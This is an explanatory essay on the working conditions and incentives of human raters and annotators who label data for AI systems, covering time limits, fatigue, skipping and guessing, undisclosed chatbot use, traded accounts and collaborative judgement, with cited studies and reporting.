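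Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines that sometimes let Google's raters rely on their own knowledge or a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in Google's training documents asked raters to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

A rater could therefore spend two minutes on the lisinopril answer, follow every instruction and still miss a wrong dose. The rating would show only that the answer looked right after a quick search, which may be enough for comparing the style of two answers but is weak evidence that the dose is safe.

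### GlobalLogic's raters and Google's reply

GlobalLogic, owned by Japan's Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's newer AI products, including Gemini. It had about 1,400 raters in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Generalists started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more.

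Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises a Guardian investigation into the same workforce. Raters with no special expertise had to check answers about astrophysics and medicine, often to tight deadlines and under guidelines that kept changing. One rater said she was pressured to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone sitting in a car who had just learned they had the disease and was searching for the text she was editing.

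Raters also found it harder to ask each other for help. In January 2025 union members used GlobalLogic's online channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned the use of those channels during working hours, which led to the labour complaint Fortune (2025) reported. Fraizer adds that content moderators at GlobalLogic could no longer ask each other too many questions, although the company expected them to be 97% accurate. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. The restrictions gave a moderator who was unsure how to apply a new guideline less chance of finding out before the deadline.

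These accounts come mostly from people in a dispute with their employer. They have an interest in linking their conditions to the quality of their work, as GlobalLogic's raters did in an open letter that the Alphabet Workers Union published. The accounts may still be accurate, and only the raters know what they left unchecked. But none of the accounts includes a count of mistaken ratings or a comparison with ratings made under a longer time limit.

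A Google spokesperson replied that the ratings help the company measure how well its systems are working but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, Google didn't use a hurried rating of the bladder cancer answer as a preference label to train a reward model.

The word "directly" doesn't rule out indirect effects, though. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 medical questions and releases the one that raters score higher. The ratings never enter the training data, but they determine which version the public uses. If hurried raters give higher scores to answers that sound confident, the company will release the version that sounds more confident, whether or not it is more accurate.

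Google's statement may also cover only some of the work. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who became one of GlobalLogic's first super raters, told Fraizer that he often graded and rewrote AI responses. He also drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. A rewritten response can serve as a training example even if the grade is used only for measurement.

### Experiments with longer deadlines

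In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray (2018) tested what happens when online workers get more time. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether reviews of car products, each 150 to 200 words long, were positive or negative. In a pilot, each review took less than 30 seconds on average. The researchers then randomly gave people a limit of one minute, one hour or one day per review. The 1,379 participants could each do up to 100 reviews, at five cents a review.

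People with longer limits kept each review open longer, averaging 66 seconds with the one-day limit and 23 seconds with the one-minute limit. Accuracy rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance. In a second experiment, with 1,079 people, average accuracy was 88.9% with one minute and 89.4% with one day, a difference that could easily have been chance.

Even the shortest limit in these experiments was twice the average time people needed, so the results are weak evidence that time limits do little harm to quality. Stackhouse's raters had 20% to 30% of the time they needed. For a 30-second review, the equivalent limit would be six to nine seconds, which is too short to read 150 words. The researchers also calculated accuracy only from reviews that people finished, so the experiments missed some of the damage a limit can do.

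The longer limit had a clearer effect on how people worked. People with only a minute for each review took more breaks between reviews, presumably because they couldn't safely stop in the middle of one. They also did less work. At four cents a review, they averaged 65 reviews, compared with 75 for people who had a day.

Yin and colleagues estimated that a client would have to pay people on the short limit an extra $0.86 to $2.32 an hour to get the same amount of work from them. The figure depends on how much of the time that a review stayed open counts as work. The extra pay is a lot for a job that paid roughly $5.40 to $9 an hour.

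The one-day limit most benefited the people who did the most online work. It increased completed reviews by about 24% among those who spent more than 30 hours a week on Mechanical Turk, but made no clear difference to those who spent ten hours or less. A company that tests a deadline on occasional workers could therefore underestimate how much it restricts full-time raters.

In the first experiment, telling people that a review took about 30 seconds reduced their mistakes, whatever their time limit. Yin and colleagues suspect that the estimate made the client seem familiar with the task, so people took more care to satisfy the client. Stackhouse said that the time limits on his own tasks seemed random, which would make the client seem unfamiliar with the work.

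### Fatigue over weeks and within a session

Fatigue is harder to study than a deadline, because people who have worked longer also differ in other ways from people who have just started. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had unusually detailed records, including the time of every label. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. The university paid them by the hour. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets.

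Agreement was measured with a version of kappa, a score that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels to choose from, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and about 68% in the last.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to less than nine by the sixth batch, but most of that change came early, when agreement was still high. Agreement fell most steeply after their speed had levelled off. The students also spent about the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

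Abdulmumin and colleagues think that two of the three students were on "autopilot" because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fully alert annotator labelling the tweets in random order would have an average run of about 1.6, given the final mix of labels. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could have produced much of the increase.

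The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar idea of where the borderline is. But agreement as high as 0.98 could also mean that the students were sitting together and discussing the tweets, even though the software didn't show them each other's labels.

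The later batches were also more spread out, partly because of university deadlines. The fifth coincided with a period of tests and assignments, and the seventh took a month. The students' other commitments, their boredom and the gaps between their labels all increased together, so three people's records aren't enough to separate their effects. Still, freelance annotators may have other commitments too, and a company that sees only the labels wouldn't know when those increased.

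*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for fatigue among people choosing between stories, a task closer to preference rating. The researchers timed annotators as they compared 60 pairs of stories. Annotators' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers considered excluding one very fast annotator, but kept that person's choices because the pace was steady and excluding those choices changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

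That check is a reasonable way to find one careless person, but it can hide large differences. The fast annotator was number six, so there were at least six people. If there were exactly six and all rated the same pairs, a change of 1.9 points means this person's results differed from the others' average by about 11 points. The check also can't detect fatigue shared by everyone, because removing any one person would make little difference.

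Longer sessions don't always reduce quality. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people labelling environmental images remotely worked for a median of 118 minutes in a session with game elements and 95 minutes in a similar session without them. Labels exactly matched the reference labels 45–50% of the time in the sessions with game elements and 51–53% of the time in two sessions without them. This gap was smaller than the differences between individuals, whose match rates ranged from 42% to 62%. But the game elements may have kept people interested for longer, and two hours of labelling is much less tiring than a full shift.

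Software designers sometimes assume that the effect of fatigue is already known. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that chooses annotators partly by their mood and tiredness. The tests used simulated annotators whose fatigue increased after set numbers of annotations. Such a test can show that the system works if people tire in this way, but it can't confirm that assumption.

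### How the order of questions changes the answers

Even alert annotators give different answers when the order of the questions changes. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and co-authors in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

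A difference of 7.3 percentage points is large for a change unrelated to the tweets. If every annotator sees the questions in the same order, the error is systematic, and hiring more annotators won't remove it. Showing half of them the questions in the other order would at least reveal the problem.

The order of the items may also affect ratings. A rater who has just read several dangerous answers about drugs may find the next one acceptable by comparison, even if it would have looked careless at the start of the day. A company can reduce this effect by giving each rater the items in a different random order. It loses that protection if it sends all the drug questions to one team and all the questions about violence to another. A manager might have good reasons to do this, such as using raters' expertise or protecting people who don't want to see violent material.

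### Indian women who review abusive material

Content moderators decide whether material breaks a rule, for example whether a video contains sexual violence. Preference rating is a different task, but the same company may employ people for both, and some data workers do a mixture. Rachael Sawyer, a generalist rater at GlobalLogic, said that her job title and description had not mentioned moderation and that she had no warning before she saw distressing content. She later worked on a project to train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, including images of child abuse.

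In February 2026 the Guardian reported on women in India who do similar work from towns and villages. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* combines that report with others from the BBC, Business Insider and India Today. The women see about 800 videos a day, many of them showing pornography, sexual assault, child abuse or other violence. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves about 36 seconds for each video.

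The reports describe disturbed sleep, strained relationships and a protective "emotional numbness". The women get little mental health support, and strict confidentiality agreements often prevent them from telling friends or family what they have seen. If they break an agreement, they can lose their jobs or face legal action. But the job lets them earn money without leaving home, which gives them a reason to stay.

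The Week uses "annotators" for several different jobs. Some of the women in these reports judge whether AI-generated text is helpful, natural-sounding, rambling or offensive, which is close to preference rating. The figure of 800 videos a day is evidence about moderators, and can't apply to those who rate text or to the many annotators who label ordinary images. The reports don't measure whether the women's decisions became less accurate.

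For her doctoral thesis, *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, Kataria (2026) used focus groups, observation and interviews to study moderators at outsourcing companies. She found that moderators got used to disturbing material that was simple to judge, and that their performance on it remained stable. Complex or unfamiliar material was a bigger problem, because moderators had to search for information and could become overloaded.

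This suggests that upsetting content doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. But Kataria works for Wipro, a large Indian outsourcing company, and thanks the business teams she studied, so the moderators may have been cautious about what they told her. Her study is also qualitative, so it doesn't measure the size of any change in accuracy. The habituation she describes may be much the same as the numbness in the press reports, viewed as a benefit to the employer instead of a harm to the worker.

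Habituation could still affect preference ratings. A moderator who has become used to violence can still recognise a video of an assault, because the rule is clear. But a rater who scores how harmful an answer is, or chooses between two borderline answers, must rely more on a personal sense of what is serious. If months of abusive videos have dulled that sense, the rater may give lower harm scores while still passing tests on obvious cases.

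Exposure to distressing material could also make raters stricter. In the PluriHarms study, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give slightly higher harm scores. Being a target of abuse is very different from reviewing it for a living, so this result doesn't show how moderators would rate, but it is a reason not to assume that exposure makes people more lenient.

### Whether strained raters prefer comforting answers

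Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Such a response reflects the user's feelings back to them and comforts them for some time before suggesting anything practical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

For example, a user writes that their father died last week and that they can't stop crying at work. One response spends four sentences on sympathy and one on asking a manager for leave. Another spends two sentences on sympathy and two on practical help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to score such responses by counting the sentences that validate the user and those that redirect them, adding one to each count, and dividing the first total by the second. The first response scores 5/2, or 2.5, and the second scores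 3/3, or 1. If the hypothesis is right, raters will choose responses like the first more often as the strain continues.

People use their own feelings as information when they judge something, so a distressed rater may respond more strongly to a comforting text. According to attachment theory, distress also makes people seek closeness and safety. The distress might come from earlier work, such as moderating videos, or from the prompts themselves if many concern suicide or abuse. If the prompts are the cause, a rater's choices should start to change during a single session.

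Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the total time they have spent on distressing material.
- The style is strongest in a model's answers to prompts about trauma or loneliness, and weakest in its answers to neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotionally charged prompts.
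- On prompts from people in distress, affected models offer much more validation relative to practical redirection.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that the companies hold. The other four are about the finished models, whose behaviour could have several other explanations. A company might deliberately make its model warm because customers like it. Features such as a voice could make a model seem more caring, and users may see emotions in it that the text doesn't support. System prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives the model) and later training could also change its style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept all of these explanations and point out that they could act alongside any effect from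 the raters.

Finding extra warmth on sad prompts, as the second prediction expects, wouldn't show that the raters were under strain. A well-rested rater would also want more sympathy in an answer about a father's death than in one about train times, and a model trained on that rater's choices would show the same pattern. Comparing the prediction only with a model that has become equally warm on every subject doesn't rule out this explanation.

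The direction of the effect is also uncertain. The kind of numbness that Indian moderators describe might make a rater impatient with long expressions of sympathy and more likely to choose a shorter, more practical response. A tight time limit could have the same result, since shorter responses take less time to read. If many raters shared this preference, it would still be a systematic error, but a company that looked only for excessive warmth would miss it.

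Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe direct evidence from preference ranking as "limited" and rely mainly on research and reporting about content moderation and safety labelling, where strain is well documented. Public sources rarely show whether the same people do both kinds of work, or in what order. Sawyer's account shows that at least one generalist rater also had to deal with abusive material, but not whether it affected her ratings.

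Even if the hypothesis is correct, the resulting model might not be less safe in every conversation. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts may be better off with a supportive reply than with a standard refusal, if the reply also directs them to help. A supportive reply is more dangerous when it offers comfort instead of directing the person to help, or when it validates a frightened user's false belief. Raters who always chose the warmer response would reward all of these replies alike.

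## Workarounds that protect a worker's score or pay

Riders in Hyderabad tap "reached" early to avoid a penalty for lateness. Similarly, annotators at an Indian outsourcing company used a "Skip Task" button to keep difficult items from lowering their accuracy.

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) is a study of two of the company's annotation centres, both in smaller cities and towns. Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours there between June and August 2022, sat beside annotators as they worked, and talked to 30 annotators and 15 team leaders and managers. Senior managers helped choose the projects, so the researchers may not have seen the worst-run ones.

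### One rating from speed, errors and goodwill

The centres rated each annotator's performance from 1 to 4. The rating combined productivity, accuracy and "goodwill".

Productivity usually meant tasks per hour. Annotators entered their count in a spreadsheet every hour, and team leaders would announce, for example, that only people who had done 25 tasks could leave for lunch. The counts also helped team leaders spot slow software or an annotator who was unsure about a task. One team leader, Das, worried that anyone who matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning, when the day's target was 250, would make more mistakes in the afternoon.

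One project supported shops without tills, where cameras and sensors tracked what shoppers picked up. Annotators in India checked the bill when the software couldn't. They might get six tasks in one hour and 20 in the next, so hourly targets didn't suit the work. The centre instead used average handling time, the mean time spent on each task. A daily report compared each annotator's average with a baseline that the client had approved, and marked it green or red.

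In a sample report, which the researchers altered for confidentiality, the team's baseline for checking a bill was 4.9 minutes, but the team took between 5.6 and 7.2 minutes on every day of the week. When a whole team misses a baseline every day, the baseline may well be too low, but the individual reports still show red marks against annotators' names. This client tracked speed even though it paid for a fixed number of staff rather than for each task.

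The centre measured accuracy through quality checks, counting an annotator's verdict as an error if a checker changed it. For the goodwill score, managers considered whether annotators followed instructions, volunteered for tasks, supported teammates, adapted to changes and avoided unplanned leave. Coming to work ill would presumably protect an annotator's goodwill score, but might lead to more mistakes.

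### How clients pushed targets up

A team set the target for a new type of task by trying the task for about an hour and sending the average count to the client for approval. On one mapping project the trial gave 50 tasks an hour, but the client had worked through some samples itself and expected 60 to 70. Going from 50 tasks an hour to 70 cuts an annotator's time for each task from 72 seconds to about 51.

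Even 50 may have been too many, because a one-hour trial measures people while the task is new to them. Kantha, a senior manager at the company's headquarters, said clients didn't acknowledge that annotators had to repeat the task every day and couldn't keep up the same count.

The company also had a reason not to resist for long, because senior managers were asking the same clients for more work while team leaders argued for lower targets. One centre began with five people on a client's project in 2012 and had more than 1,500 working for that client ten years later.

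Similar time pressure exists elsewhere. Chandhiramowuli's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* quotes a senior manager in India who called six seconds the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object. In the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the data workers who received a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

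Workers can meet a time limit by doing some of the work off the clock. An AI trainer writing in The Spinoff earned $25 an hour for a set number of minutes, then about $14 an hour until the task timed out. The trainer said that on many projects people had to accept the lower rate, prepare without pay or submit poor work. Unpaid preparation may protect the quality of the answer, but it makes the recorded handling time too short. A client that uses those times to set the next limit will make the problem worse.

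### Skipping the hard cases

Teju, an annotator on a product-matching project, had to decide whether two listings were for the same product. She couldn't tell whether one was a film or a video game, and her colleagues read the descriptions and weren't sure either. One of them, Ram, told her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!"

Skipping ambiguous tasks can improve an annotator's score. Suppose an annotator receives 100 pairs of products. Ninety are easy, and the annotator spends a minute on each and makes no mistakes. The other ten are ambiguous, and the annotator spends five minutes on each and gets half of them wrong. Doing all 100 takes 140 minutes, or about 43 pairs an hour, with 95% accuracy. If the annotator skips the ambiguous ones immediately, the rate rises to 60 an hour and accuracy to 100%.

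The client would see both measures improve, but it would have no answers for the ten hardest pairs. It needs those answers most, because it asks people to match products when its software can't do so confidently.

Skipping a pair is more honest than guessing, and a client that receives the skipped pairs with an explanation can pass them to someone who knows about films. Skipping does harm if the pairs disappear from the dataset or go to another annotator who has the same reason to skip them. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues don't measure how often annotators skipped or what happened to the pairs afterwards.

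A manager on the checkout project said its internal audit found that submitted tasks were 99.5% accurate. That may reflect excellent work, but an accuracy rate based only on submitted tasks can't show whether annotators avoided any items. To find out, a client could record how often annotators skip each type of item and give a sample of the skipped items to someone with no hourly target.

None of these annotators compared model answers. Most of the projects were for retail or mapping, and the fieldwork took place before ChatGPT came out. The incentive probably carries over, because a rater with a speed target, an error count and a skip button also has good reason to avoid slow, doubtful items. In safety work, these include the question about injecting a drug. If raters skipped such items, a reward model would be trained on many obvious cases and few that show how much caution is too much.

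Raters may guess if they can't skip a task, or if handing back too many tasks would lock them out. Stackhouse said such lockouts happened at Google. A guess is harder to detect than a skip because it looks like any other label.

### Guessing what the checker will choose

The error count at the two centres also gave annotators a reason to predict the checker's verdict instead of giving their own. Suppose a rater thinks Response B is the better answer to the injection question, but sees a 70% chance that the checker prefers A. Choosing B carries a 70% risk of an error on the rater's record and choosing A a 30% risk, so A is safer even if the rater is certain that B is better.

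This gives annotators an incentive to guess the checker's answer, but Chandhiramowuli and colleagues don't report seeing anyone do so, and no known study measures how often preference raters do. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* does suggest that people can predict each other's answers when their pay depends on it.

Raters who guess what the checker will choose could make a divided group look unanimous. When five raters split three to two in favour of A, only four of the ten possible pairs of raters agree. If the two who prefer B choose A because they expect the checker to, all ten pairs agree, and the company would see a clear verdict even though two raters still prefer B.

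Whether it is a mistake for raters to predict the checker's answer depends on what the company wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements, called extension, evidence and authority. If raters are there to extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, predicting a well-trained checker is close to doing the job properly. If their judgements are evidence of which response is better, five predictions of the same checker provide little more evidence than one. If raters have some authority to decide how a model should behave, for instance as members of the public, predicting the checker replaces their view with the checker's.

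The usual quality checks would miss the problem and might encourage it. A rater who predicts checkers well will agree with other raters, do well on test items that checkers have labelled, and probably give the same answer twice. A better check would ask some raters, without affecting their scores, which response they prefer and which they think the checker would choose. If their earlier paid labels match the second answer wherever the two answers differ, they were probably guessing the checker's choice when they gave those labels.

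### Answers produced with AI tools

A rater can also ask a chatbot to do the task. This saves time and may produce a better-written explanation, especially for someone working in a second language.

Early estimates suggested that crowd workers very commonly used language models to do their tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one when asked to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then put the share at about a third among 168 people on Prolific. The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

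In a second experiment, they tried to discourage AI use among 720 people. The estimated share who used AI was 28% with no restrictions, and 16% when they asked people not to use it and showed the text as an image. The AI summaries kept more of the abstracts' important keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but were more alike. They would have misled a client that wanted to know how people summarise, though they might have pleased one that wanted only good summaries.

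The best current estimate is far lower, at 1% of submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly with their records on the site. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions. The share didn't noticeably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

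About 68% of the 408 had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Much of the gap between the newer 1% figure and the 2023 estimates comes from the choice of task, since the newer figure covers more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. The 1% could still be too low, because three-quarters of the people who shared their histories also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does, which could make the figure too high.

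Self-reports are less useful. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate group, 11% said they had used AI in at least one Prolific study. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a crowdsourcing platform reported using language models for open-ended questions. Some people also deny using AI. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted to it.

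Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, almost the same share as for other submissions. This included all 60 submissions for which the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was available. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Preference labels have the same problem, because a click on Response A contains no text for a detector to analyse.

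#### AI use among commercial raters

The 1% figure comes from research participants, mostly in short studies. Commercial raters may do the same work for months, which gives them more reason to automate it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Contractors on one project rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, including for flattery. One interviewee said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught" using AI. Another admitted using it, saying "I just needed a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

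Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox spoke to, regards this as a clear breach of contract. It says it hires people for their expertise and judgement, invests heavily in detecting AI use, and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. But the guidelines for human annotators on the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) dataset mention the use of language models, so that project apparently allowed some assistance.

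Undisclosed chatbot use is a bigger problem because the developer thinks it has a human opinion. If three of five raters give the injection question to the same chatbot, the developer counts one judgement as three independent ones. Developers already use AI judges deliberately, and those can be good, but a developer who checks such a judge against human labels may end up comparing one model with another.

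Test items with known answers won't reveal AI use if the chatbot answers them correctly. A company is more likely to detect it by looking for patterns across a person's work, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. Reviewers on an OpenAI project get similar instructions, which are to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue and to avoid AI detectors because they are unreliable. But finishing very quickly can count as a warning sign, so an honest rater who hurries to make up for unpaid waiting might look suspicious.

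Some raters save effort without AI. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose responses at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that annotators don't set out to provide bad data, but will answer at random to save effort if nobody monitors them. Suppose ten people rate pairs in which one response is obviously better, and nine always choose it. On average, 95% of the labels will be right if the tenth person chooses at random, and 90% if that person always picks the worse response. Test items would catch both, unless the rater recognised which items were tests.

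Checks don't always catch bad work before the worker is paid. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a Scale AI programme that was meant to use experts to train Google's models. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and many were still paid. Scale AI disputed the story, saying in a reply quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that its safeguards caught spam and removed it before customers received the data. Both accounts could be true, since a company can pay for bad work and still remove it before delivery.

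### Traded accounts

A rating record usually identifies an account, and the person using it may not be its owner. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Some people buy an account. Others do the tasks for an owner in Europe or North America and share the pay. The reporters advertised for workers who would keep 40% of an account's earnings and spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said an account owner in Canada already gave him 50%.

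People trade accounts because platforms pay different rates in different countries. A 40% share of the $15 an hour that John started on in Brighton is $6. The Outlier worker in India who compared model answers would have earned $2 an hour at most. A man in India offered the reporters an Indian account for $25, but few people wanted one because the pay was low. Buyers also risk being cheated. One seller took $100 from a reporter, asked for another $50 and never handed over the account.

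Traded accounts probably affect preference ratings. Nearly all the workers in AlgorithmWatch's earlier interviews had helped train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating answers. But nobody knows what share of ratings comes from traded accounts.

The records can then be wrong about the rater's country, qualifications and identity. If two people share an account, a self-consistency check may compare judgements from different people. A check on agreement between raters may compare two judgements by the same person if that person uses several accounts. A man in Kenya who said he managed a team of workers told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

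A rater's location matters more for some tasks than others. A mathematician in Nairobi can check a proof as well as one in Toronto. But if a company asks British raters whether a response gives the right helpline, someone who has never lived in Britain may not know. Indian delivery riders sometimes let friends use their accounts too, and the customer still gets the meal, but a company buying ratings may be paying specifically for the views or local knowledge of the person who signed up.

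Platforms treat traded accounts as fraud, and some sellers clearly are fraudsters. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting work, that it monitors behaviour in real time, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them if necessary. Platforms have a reason to keep checking after sign-up, because an account's owner can pass the first identity check and then let someone else do the work.

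Stricter checks can also remove experienced raters. Ukoh (2026) writes in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* that Outlier froze thousands of Nigerian accounts after videos about getting round its location rules attracted many new users. Some who lost access had worked there for months. They had broken the rules too, but that doesn't mean their ratings were bad.

The monitoring has led to complaints from people who work under their own names. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports accusations that the company tracks workers and passes their data to third parties without consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the complaints and said that it discloses its practices and contributors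 agree to them. By early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

A platform might need less personal information if it examined the ratings more closely. If an account's working hours, speed and answers to repeated items all change in the same week, someone else may have taken it over. But the owner may have started a second job, so the platform would still need to ask the owner before closing the account.

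## Skill and cooperation that the record leaves out

Outlier treats two people sharing an account as fraud. At the two Indian annotation centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied, several people often worked under one name too, but they did so openly and to get the answer right.

Much of this help was quick. An annotator who couldn't make out a blurry video would tilt the monitor towards the next desk and ask whether the shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. Others asked whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. The shops were mostly in Europe, North America and other rich regions, and some of the products were unfamiliar to people in small Indian towns.

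The most elaborate example came from the project for shops without tills. An adult entered a shop with three children, who ran between the aisles grabbing items, several of which the adult put back. The software produced a bill, and three or four annotators had to check that it covered only what the family took home. Each annotator followed one child through the video and noted which items stayed in the cart, and then they decided together whether the bill was right.

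### What a record with one name misses

The centre's records linked each verdict to one annotator. If three people each spent six minutes on the family's bill, the record would show one person's six minutes instead of the full 18. Six minutes is still over the baseline in the project's sample report, so that person would get a red mark. The two helpers would have no recorded work for that time. If a checker later changed the verdict, the error would count against one person, although all three had agreed on it.

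The goodwill part of the performance score gave annotators some credit for supporting teammates. But it was a general judgement of each person, so it couldn't show which verdicts annotators had reached together.

The client's contract also left out checking. It covered only a fixed number of annotators, but the centre checked every task with its own staff and at its own expense. A manager, Balaji, said the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time. Hoping to change that, the centre presented its audit results to the client and offered a dedicated checking team if the client would pay for one. The centre's reported accuracy of 99.5% was good publicity, but it gave the client no obvious reason to pay for more checkers.

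This arrangement was a bargain for the client, but it depended on the centre's hope of a bigger contract. If the centre lost that hope and stopped checking, more mistakes would get through without any change in the number of annotators or their handling times.

### Several labels from one conversation

Asking a colleague seems to improve the answer. In *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018), pairs of Mechanical Turk workers labelled images, read text in pictures and transcribed speech. Each worker first answered alone, then saw their partner's answer, discussed both answers in a chat room for two minutes and could change their own. On all three tasks, workers in pairs did significantly better than people who worked alone. In the chat logs, most workers pointed out things their partners had missed or didn't know.

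The benefit of discussing tasks didn't carry over to similar tasks that workers later did alone. In a second set of experiments, on nutrition, people improved on later tasks only if those tasks used related concepts and an expert had also given feedback. Annotators may therefore need their neighbours' help every day, not just during training.

However, conferring can make each rater more accurate but their combined ratings less reliable. Suppose five raters judge a question that has a right answer, and each would get it right 70% of the time alone. If they work separately, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and all five are wrong on only about one question in 400. Now suppose they talk first and all submit the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Each rater is more accurate than before, but the majority is right slightly less often, and all five are wrong on one question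 in five.

The developer would count one judgement as five, as with raters who secretly use the same chatbot. Statisticians can correct for overlap by counting the labels as fewer than five, but they need to know which labels overlap. If the developer keeps only the most popular label, even a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result look the same. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* calls ignoring disagreement in this way a common oversight.

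The Indian study describes tasks each recorded under one annotator's name, so a joint verdict counted only once. A joint verdict can be counted more than once when a company sends the same pair of responses to several raters who sit together or share a chat group. How often this happens in preference rating is unknown.

A conversation can also affect how people rate items that nobody discussed. For *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical evidence. They often disagreed about how the summaries described the patients and outcomes, so the researchers had them discuss documents they had rated differently. The evaluators then rated 15 other documents separately and agreed more on those than on the full set of 75 documents that two people had rated. The discussion had presumably given them a shared way of reading the questions.

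Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 62% of the time. In the next round, a newcomer joined two experienced annotators, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The experienced pair may have learned to recognise real stigma, or they may have stopped noticing milder forms of it.

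A company could let raters discuss their answers and still measure how far they agree independently by recording each rater's answer before and after the discussion, as Ho and Yin did. The second answers would include what raters learned from each other. Recording both takes longer, and it could backfire if managers used the changes to score raters, because those who feared looking indecisive would stop changing their answers.

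### Whose judgement counts

Clients rarely hear what annotators know about the data. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), the Google researchers Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who ran annotation companies or managed projects in several countries, and 12 AI practitioners, mostly in the United States. They concluded that the interests and values of people higher up dictate how annotators work.

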